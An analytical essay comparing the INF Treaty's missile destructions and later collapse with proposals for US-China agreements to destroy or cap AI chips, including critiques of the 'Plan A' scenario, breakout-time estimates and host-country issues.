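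Both countries kept the great majority of their nuclear weapons, however, and the United States kept the kinds in which it was strongest. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft. According to Chekov, in January 1991 American heavy bombers had 1,700 nuclear cruise missiles and Soviet bombers had 800, while at sea the United States had 350 and the Soviet Union 146. Chekov, of the Moscow university MGIMO, quotes the American military analyst Michael Kofman, who called the treaty "one of America's best arms control deals" because it suited a sea power much better than a land power.

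Soviet leaders expected to deal with the other missiles in later talks, but the treaties that followed barely limited them. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, counts a heavy bomber as one warhead even if it can carry two dozen cruise missiles.

Russian critics are especially bitter about the SS-23, which the Soviet Union gave up although it said the missile's range was below the treaty's threshold. Some Russian experts believe the United States agreed in return to stop developing a new short-range missile. American officials said they had made no such promise, and Gorbachev was still complaining about it to Secretary of State Baker in May 1989. The United States canceled the new missile a year later, but Chekov attributes this to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. A similar quarrel could follow an AI agreement if, for example, China destroyed chips on the unwritten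 understanding that the United States would relax its export controls.

The INF Treaty is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than it appears from the missile totals. The Soviet Union, which gave up more missiles, was ahead in that type of weapon but falling behind in the wider competition. The United States is ahead in both AI chips and AI models, so it would be giving up more from a much stronger position.

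### Three countries and three rules

Whether an agreement entrenches the leader depends heavily on how it divides the cuts. In a hypothetical example that isn't from any of the proposals, one country has 10 units of AI computing, its main rival has 1 and a small state has 0.2.

A ratio of 10 to 1 is somewhat too high for the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so the ratio would be almost 3 to 1 even if China had all the others. These figures go by location, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably miss many smuggled ones. If the leader's 10 units stand for the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents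 in the United States, the small state has about 280,000, slightly fewer than in the one data center that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Small state | Leader compared with rival | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| Everyone destroys 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Nobody may have more than 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | Equal | 0 |
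| Nobody may have any | 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal | 0 |

Equal percentage cuts would preserve the leader's relative advantage in chips and lengthen its head start in training, even though they sound fair. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and needs one month to train a certain model with all of them, so the rival needs ten. If both destroyed 90 percent of their chips, the leader would destroy ten times as many as its rival but would still have ten times as many left. The leader would then need ten months to train the model and the rival would need 100, so the leader's head start would grow from nine months to seven and a half years. Better algorithms would shorten both times, but the rival would still have a good reason to refuse.

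An equal ceiling of 1 unit would favor the rival, which would catch up with the leader without destroying any chips. The small state would also gain, rising from a fiftieth of the leader's computing to a fifth, and it could build another 0.8 units before reaching the ceiling.

Requiring every country to eliminate all the chips covered by the ban would be closest to the INF Treaty. The leader would give up the most, but the three countries might still be very unequal in their ability to build new chips. If the agreement collapsed and each resumed production at its old relative pace, the leader would be ten times ahead again from the first month.

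All three rules bind the small state, whereas the INF Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. If only the leader and its rival went to zero, the small state's 0.2 units would make it the strongest AI power. China was in a comparable position in 1987. It pressed the superpowers to make their ban worldwide so that the Soviet Union couldn't keep its missiles in Asia. It also opposed including Britain and France, because the limits might later spread to its own arsenal. Chekov writes that China then built its missile force mainly around ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges.

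The superpowers could tolerate leaving other countries unrestricted because they still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. Two countries that had destroyed all their AI chips would have nothing similar to fall back on, so they would probably insist on binding everyone else. The INF Treaty avoided the charge of entrenchment largely because it didn't restrict weaker countries, and an AI agreement could hardly do the same.

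### What the leaders would lose and what they would keep

A large cut at home would still be good evidence that the leading states meant what they said. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which is what the largest known data center cost, the American stock cost roughly $700 billion to buy and house, and the Chinese stock about $100 billion. A government that only wanted to stay ahead could do so more cheaply, for instance through export controls, which put most of the burden on the countries that can't buy the chips. Other governments could also watch the destruction, whereas they would have to take a promise of future restraint on trust.

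The leaders could shift some of the burden to others, though. Companies and hospitals in countries without large data centers use American models, and they would lose access to them. A country with chips abroad could also choose to destroy those first. Suppose one of the leader's 10 units is in the small state, and a ceiling requires the leader to destroy 9. If the leader started with the unit abroad, the small state would lose access to five times as much computing as it owns.

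The leaders would also keep their model weights, their experts and, unless the agreement closed them, their chip factories. A cluster small enough to escape the draft rules of Scher and colleagues can hold a model with a trillion weights. After a deep cut, the country that had trained the best models could keep using them on whatever hardware the agreement allowed, while everyone else would have very little hardware to train competing ones. The leaders could deal with this by publishing their models and methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Kokotajlo's Plan A, takes a step in this direction by making all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leading ones. But published weights would be available to criminals and terrorists as well as to small states, and no government could take them back.

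A ban on rebuilding would be hardest to defend to countries that never had many chips. They would give up the chance to build a large AI industry, while the leaders would already have had years of profits and research from theirs. In return, the plan by Scher and colleagues would preserve these countries' access to current AI applications. But an agreement that destroyed most of the chips would leave less computing to share.

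Small states might also care about who wrote the rules, and destroying chips wouldn't give them a vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would sit on the council. In the Plan A scenario, the world bans training methods that most nations consider unsafe, but the nations' votes are weighted by "bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this merely gives powerful countries better information before they force their will on others.

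Of the three rules, an equal ceiling answers the entrenchment charge best, because the leaders have to make cuts while the others keep some room to grow. But growth by the others could raise the world total. The three countries in the example start with a total of 11.2 units. If 50 countries each built up to a ceiling of 1, the world would have 50 units, and even a ceiling of 0.2 would allow 10, nearly as many as the three hold now. An agreement meant to slow AI development worldwide would therefore also need a limit on the total, and the countries would have to bargain over how to divide it.

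The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how such bargaining can go wrong. The United States, Britain and Japan all scrapped warships, but the treaty fixed the size of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower figure, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Would Washington and Beijing accept equal limits?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI in Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks an agreement to limit AI development is very unlikely at present. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. China still believes it can overtake them. Both governments worry about AI's dangers, but McGuire argues that they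 care more about being first.

McGuire bases his pessimism on the history of arms control. Most of the American agreements with Moscow that he reviews came when the two sides were roughly equal overall, and kept them that way. START and New START, for example, gave both sides the same limits on long-range weapons. He treats the INF Treaty as an exception that "heavily favored the United States". McGuire thinks Gorbachev accepted it because he had concluded that the Soviet Union couldn't afford to continue the arms race. McGuire finds no case in which a leading country gave up its overall advantage in a strategically critical technology, or in which a trailing country accepted limits on such a technology before deciding that it had lost.

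By that standard, none of the three rules looks promising. Equal percentage cuts would constrain China while it still hoped to win. A common ceiling near China's present level would also constrain it then, by stopping its growth, and would end the United States' lead in hardware. A limit of zero would have both effects too.

McGuire generalizes from fewer than ten agreements, and historians can explain the INF Treaty in other ways. Chekov agrees that the treaty was lopsided but puts more weight on Gorbachev's political aims. Gorbachev wanted a new relationship with the West and thought unequal cuts were worth accepting to get one. If Chekov is right, a trailing country might accept a bad bargain for reasons other than defeat, but it would need a leader with unusual hopes for better relations with its rival.

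McGuire advises Washington to first convince China that it can't catch up, so that China will want a deal sooner. This might work, but the resulting agreement would confirm the entrenchment charge, since he wants it to preserve the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not agree to slow AI on terms that keep it permanently in second place. He too wants the United States to pressure China, but for a deal that restrains both countries.

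China doesn't appear to have given up. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to spend about ten years catching up in chipmaking while keeping the gap in AI models to a year or two, partly by smuggling chips and stealing technology. McGuire considers the hardware gap much harder to close. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he rejected the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. But his theory depends on when Chinese leaders come to agree with him. Until they do, a freeze or an equal percentage cut would mean abandoning their plan partway through.

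Other writers think the trailing country has more to gain. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* argues that whichever country is behind generally has the stronger reason to want a deal. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, says that China strongly favors AI arms control for a sinister reason. On this account, American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. Supervised destruction is less exposed to this objection than rules on how companies use their chips, because nobody can misuse a chip that inspectors have watched being ground up. The objection still applies to any chips that China never declared.

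Another argument, made by Martin and Kelly (2026) in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, is that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country, whatever its position. This is easiest to accept if a race is likely to end with nobody in control of the result, since even the country that finished first would then lose.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doesn't think a shared danger is enough to secure a deal, and he criticizes Plan A for passing over the question of relative power. The plan would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Those terms might attract Beijing, but Friedman expects Washington to reject them for the same reason. If a deal kept the United States far ahead, he thinks China would see it as "technologically enforced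 containment". Better inspections can't secure a deal if no division of the benefits suits both sides.

Friedman reports that Plan A's own team gives the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. He would begin with smaller steps that governments could reverse, such as limited inspections of declared civilian data centers in exchange for some relief from export controls. Destruction fits this approach poorly because it is irreversible. A country could, however, destroy a small batch of old chips without losing much, which would let both sides practice the procedure before they argued about ratios.

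### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026, but neither meeting produced a limit on chips. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

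In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to make their behavior less mysterious and reduce the risk of an accidental conflict. She argues that they aren't arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against approaching the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, in response to an earlier proposal by McGuire for some constraints on China and "modest" ones on the United States.

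A channel for AI incidents would be a modest measure, but it could one day carry notices about data centers and chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987, three months before they signed the INF Treaty, and then used them to announce missile eliminations.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024, that people should control decisions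 to use nuclear weapons.

Chips remained a source of conflict. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best AI chip China could buy, and that China was ordering few because it wanted to develop its own. He also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

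These positions are very different from those of 1987. Reagan had proposed a ban on the missiles six years before the treaty, and by the last year of negotiations the American and Soviet governments were mainly arguing about terms. As of 2026, neither leading state has publicly proposed reducing its own stock of AI chips.

### The countries that host the hardware

Even if the United States and China were both willing, they couldn't settle the matter alone, because more than a sixth of the world's AI computing is in other countries. The INF Treaty dealt with a smaller version of this problem. The United States had stationed missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and had a site prepared for them in the Netherlands. The treaty classed all five as basing countries. On 11 December 1987, three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, the five signed an agreement with the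 United States that allowed Soviet inspectors onto their territory. East Germany and Czechoslovakia made a similar arrangement with the Soviet Union for American inspectors.

An AI agreement could use the same structure, with the United States and China setting the cuts in the main treaty and separate agreements with host countries covering inspectors' access and the removal of chips. These hosts would have much more to negotiate about than the countries that hosted INF missiles did. The NATO hosts didn't own the American missiles, which earned them nothing and had provoked huge protests in several of their cities. Host countries today want data centers, and the Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers. A government that had helped pay for a data center would expect compensation, and perhaps a guaranteed share of the remaining computing power.

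West Germany is the nearest parallel. It owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, but American forces controlled the warheads. The country gave up little when Chancellor Kohl promised to scrap the missiles, since it would have had little use for them without the warheads. A Gulf state that owns American chips is less dependent on its supplier than West Germany was, because the chips keep working after delivery, although it would eventually need spare parts and newer models.

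Friedman complains that Plan A treats host countries as convenient locations, especially in Kokotajlo's proposal for Canada and Mongolia. He expects hosts and suppliers such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. He also thinks that placing data centers within a rival's reach could tempt the rival to seize or sabotage them in a crisis.

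The parties would also have to decide whether hosted chips counted toward the owner's total or the host's. If they counted toward the host's, an American company could move chips abroad to get them off the American total, and a small state that welcomed them might exceed an equal ceiling. Counting them toward the owner's total would prevent this, but the owner could then destroy its chips abroad first. The side agreements could require owners to make the same percentage cut in every country where they had chips.

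A host that owned chips would also have a reason to delay signing, because its chips would become more valuable as the leaders destroyed theirs. NATO's basing countries signed almost six months before the INF Treaty took effect. The United States and China would be wise to get the hosts' signatures just as early, before destroying any chips at home.

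## What does the treaty's collapse show about how long destruction lasts?

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, with inspections only in the first 13. The destroyed missiles never returned to service, but within seven years of the treaty's end, Russia and the United States had each deployed new ground-launched missiles with the banned ranges.

### The missile that ended the treaty

The United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile in 2014 and later identified it as the 9M729. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* (2025) reports an American estimate that the missile's maximum range is about 2,350 kilometers. Russia said it could fly only 480 kilometers, just below the treaty's 500-kilometer threshold.

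In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Either test alone might have passed as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

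American inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, but inspectors might have missed the 9M729 even if they had continued. They had monitored the gate at Votkinsk, while Novator, which developed the missile, was in Yekaterinburg. Their short-notice visits had covered only sites listed under the treaty. The American claim that the missile violated the treaty rested on intelligence that Washington mostly kept secret, so outsiders couldn't settle the dispute.

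Russia countered that the launchers at Aegis Ashore, the American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland, were banned because they are similar to the ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States replied that the sites lacked the equipment and software to fire Tomahawks. Meduza reports that Russia later offered not to deploy the 9M729's launchers if the United States kept Aegis Ashore out of Eastern Europe and both sides allowed inspections.

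China gave Washington another reason to leave. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. Russia had also complained about its neighbors' missiles, and in 2007 the United States and Russia invited the rest of the world to join the ban. China had little reason to accept, because it would have had to destroy most of its missile force.

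President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019 and left exactly six months later. The notice period didn't keep the ban working, because Washington suspended its obligations when it gave notice and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's in March.

### What came back

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States launched a Tomahawk from the ground and flew it more than 500 kilometers. The ground-launched cruise missiles that workers had sawed up at Davis-Monthan were also a version of the Tomahawk. The United States could do this so quickly because the treaty had let the Navy keep its own version, which kept the design and the people who built it available.

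Getting the missile to soldiers took longer. The Army first sent Typhon, a launcher for Tomahawks and another missile, overseas in April 2024. It chose the Philippines, within range of China, which suggests the argument about China was more than an excuse.

After the treaty ended, Russia announced a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned, but Meduza notes that it never published the terms and that nobody had the right to inspect. Russia may also have had no new missiles ready to deploy, apart from the disputed 9M729. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It dropped the moratorium in August 2025, after Putin said production had begun and the first Oreshnik had reached the troops. In December 2025 Russia announced that a unit in Belarus had gone on duty with the missile, and in January 2026 it fired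 another at western Ukraine.

The Pentagon described the Oreshnik as based on the RS-26, a missile from the Moscow institute that had designed the SS-20. The Votkinsk factory kept building that institute's intercontinental missiles while the treaty was in force. After the SS-20s were eliminated, Russia therefore still had both the designers and a factory that could make a similar missile.

Still, for 28 years after the last SS-20 exploded at Kapustin Yar, neither country could threaten Europe with the missiles that had caused the crisis. A government that wanted such weapons again had to pay for new ones, test them and train new crews. Russia's later moratorium gave other countries much less protection, because Russia could end it with an announcement.

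### How quickly could AI computing come back?

The United States and Russia both rebuilt their missiles with industries that had never closed. How fast a country could rebuild its AI computing would also depend on what had happened to the chip factories. The estimates below are rough and don't come from the proposals. They show how long a country would need to install 100,000 H100-equivalents after deciding to break or leave an agreement. That is about a third of the computing power of Colossus 1.

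If states had destroyed their AI chips but left the factories that make them running, a country could get new chips quickly. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 100,000 H100s about every five days in the third quarter of 2026. Installing them would take longer. xAI says it needed 122 days in 2024 to set up the first 100,000 chips at Colossus, which it built in a former appliance factory. A country with empty data halls could probably work faster, so one to four months seems reasonable. If the factories had been making only phone chips, the wait would be four or five months longer, because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the plant before packaging and testing.

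Factories that had closed but kept their equipment would also need time to restart. After a fire in March 2021, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas took about three months to bring a plant at Naka back to full capacity. Renesas makes less advanced chips than TSMC, and it still had its staff and suppliers. If closed factories restarted that quickly, a country could have its 100,000 H100-equivalents in eight months to a year. After several years of closure, many engineers would have found other jobs and some suppliers would have gone out of business, so one to two years is a better guess. But there is little experience of restarting an advanced chip plant after so long.

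Dismantled factories would take much longer to replace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says building large data centers and expanding chip production both take multiple years. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took four and a half years even though TSMC is the world's most experienced chipmaker and all its suppliers were still in business.

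If the suppliers' plants were also destroyed, Scher and colleagues' estimate of "a decade or more" is believable. ASML shipped its first experimental extreme ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use the technology in mass production until 2019. A second attempt should be faster because engineers would already know that the machines can work, but they would have to remake thousands of specialized parts and rebuild the companies that supply them.

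These times would differ between countries. The United States depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, so it might be unable to make enough chips even if it kept its own plants open. China is behind today but has been trying to build a complete chip industry at home, and it might recover faster from an agreement that closed the most advanced foreign plants and left older ones open.

### What better algorithms do to a cut

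A country may also need fewer chips by the time it breaks the agreement. Suppose that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, and that the agreement leaves a share *r* of the chips. The remaining chips can do what the full stock could do at the start after *t* years, where

*t* = log(1/*r*) / log(*f*)

For a 90 percent cut, *r* is 0.1. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, *t* is 1/0.778, or about 1.3 years. Scher and colleagues use a slower rate, threefold a year, so *t* is 2.1 years.

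| Share of chips destroyed | Offset at sixfold a year | Offset at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 25 months |
| 99% | 31 months | 50 months |

The cut would still have an effect after those dates, because without it developers would have the better algorithms and at least ten times as many chips. Apart from the effect of any new chips, a lasting 90 percent cut would therefore keep AI development one to two years behind where it would otherwise be, but it wouldn't hold AI at a fixed level.

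The same arithmetic changes the value of a long breakout time. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a country would need after each wait to do work that takes 100,000 today.

| Time after the agreement begins | Needed at threefold a year | Needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (factories running) | 69,000 | 55,000 |
| 18 months (factories closed but intact) | 19,000 | 6,800 |
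| 5 years (chip factories dismantled) | 410 | 13 |
| 10 years (suppliers dismantled too) | 2 | Less than 1 |

The last two rows are hard to take literally because they assume that research would continue at its recent pace for years after governments had destroyed most of the computers researchers use. But even if the requirement took ten years to fall as far as it now falls in three and a third at the threefold rate, the country would need about 2,600 H100-equivalents. It might have hidden that many before the agreement began, in which case it wouldn't need a factory.

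How much research would slow is uncertain, because some discoveries depend on big experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses a mistake in how developers divided their computing between larger models and more training data, which they corrected only in 2022. The post suggests that this took years partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. An agreement that banned such runs could have delayed the discovery.

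A cut may affect other improvements less. According to the same post, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, makes models two or perhaps three times as efficient. A twofold gain would offset the destruction of half the world's chips, and a company could apply such a design as soon as someone published it. Existing AI models can also help with research. If progress fell to half its recent speed, the times in the first table would double, so the effect of a 90 percent cut would last between two and a half and a little over four years.

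For these reasons, the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts both the use of chips and research into better training methods. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a government could try to ban new algorithms but that "you can't really uninvent" them. Plan A would therefore steer progress toward larger training runs on more hardware, in data centers that a government can switch off or destroy.

### How Plan A prepares for failure

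In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, argues that its deal shouldn't try to hold AI back forever. START and New START together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. He thinks that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, rivals won't be able to make a deal that works without trust. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

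*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, declare their computing power and pause training. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, including that progress should be reversible. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, about 3,000 times as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025.

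China's new data centers would go in Canada and the United States' in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them. The owners would be expected to destroy the chips before losing them.

Each country would keep some chips in what Forethought calls cold storage, out of the other's reach. These chips would be divided as they were before the deal, with 80 percent in the United States and 8 percent in China. But in 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's total computing and China 20 percent. If both sides carried out their threats, China's computing would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

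Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought critique, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works against the plan, because fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheated. The United States doesn't launch nuclear missiles at Russia because Russia would launch its own. By the same logic, China wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy American data centers after the United States broke the deal, because the United States would then destroy China's.

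Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and says it should be, because nobody should destroy an economy over a tariff. He expects a government to act if it feared something worse, such as a rival about to gain complete control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described how the threat could fail. A new American president might believe that researchers had made superintelligence safe and decide to build it. Other governments might doubt this but be unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger that probably wouldn't materialize. He thinks even this would be better than today's race, because years of slower and more open research would have come first.

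It might also be hard to tell whether the deal had been broken. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan on LessWrong notes that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while the evidence of an AI emergency might be a disputed judgment by a panel of experts. The critic also worries that a country less dependent on AI could start the destruction deliberately, because its rival would lose more. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that point. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better proposal, but that research everyone could see and a mutual threat would still be better than no agreement.

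Davidson warns that even a few days' delay could be fatal, because by then a country breaking the deal might have finished building superintelligence or copied its model weights elsewhere. He suggests barring countries from keeping troops near their own foreign data centers. He also raises the possibility of letting AI systems bomb the sites without human approval. That would address hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous. Friedman lists false alarms among the dangers of exposed data centers, and adds that owners in a crisis might feel they had to use the chips before losing them.

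Chip factories would be targets as well as data centers, because if they survived, the country that broke the deal could soon replace what it had lost. By the 2030s, robots might be able to replace the factories. Davidson says the plan would put both in zones that the other side could destroy, and he concludes that carrying out the threat could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Enlarging the deal would create another problem. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

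A reader quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* shares Luisa Rodriguez's doubt that Canadians would host Chinese data centers. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote the post, doesn't consider getting them to agree an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good enough. Davidson's objection seems more serious, because it would still apply even if every host agreed.

### Six months' notice

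The INF Treaty allowed a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, provided it explained them and gave six months' notice. That was useful warning for missiles because neither country could have rebuilt its old arsenal in that time, although the United States was able to test a Tomahawk within weeks of leaving. Each country also had thousands of other nuclear weapons in the meantime.

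Six months' notice would be far less useful against a country with running chip factories, which could install 100,000 H100-equivalents soon after the notice expired. It could prepare data halls and power supplies during the notice period without making any banned chips. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help more, mainly because the departing country would have to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it left. It might refuse, and other countries would then have to decide quickly whether to use force.

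Under Plan A, a formal notice period would hardly matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that the computing available in 2033 could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to about two weeks. The scenario instead relies on other governments seeing dangerous research in public logs as it happens and being able to destroy the hardware at once. An agreement that had destroyed most chips and dismantled the factories that make them would give diplomats more time, as long as few chips were hidden and algorithms hadn't improved too much.

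Kokotajlo also wants the two governments to stay in much closer contact than a treaty usually requires. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly talking and planning together. The INF countries had similar contact while their inspectors were visiting each other's bases. After the inspections ended, the Special Verification Commission, their forum for disputes, did not meet between 2003 and 2016. The United States says Russia tested the 9M729 during those years.
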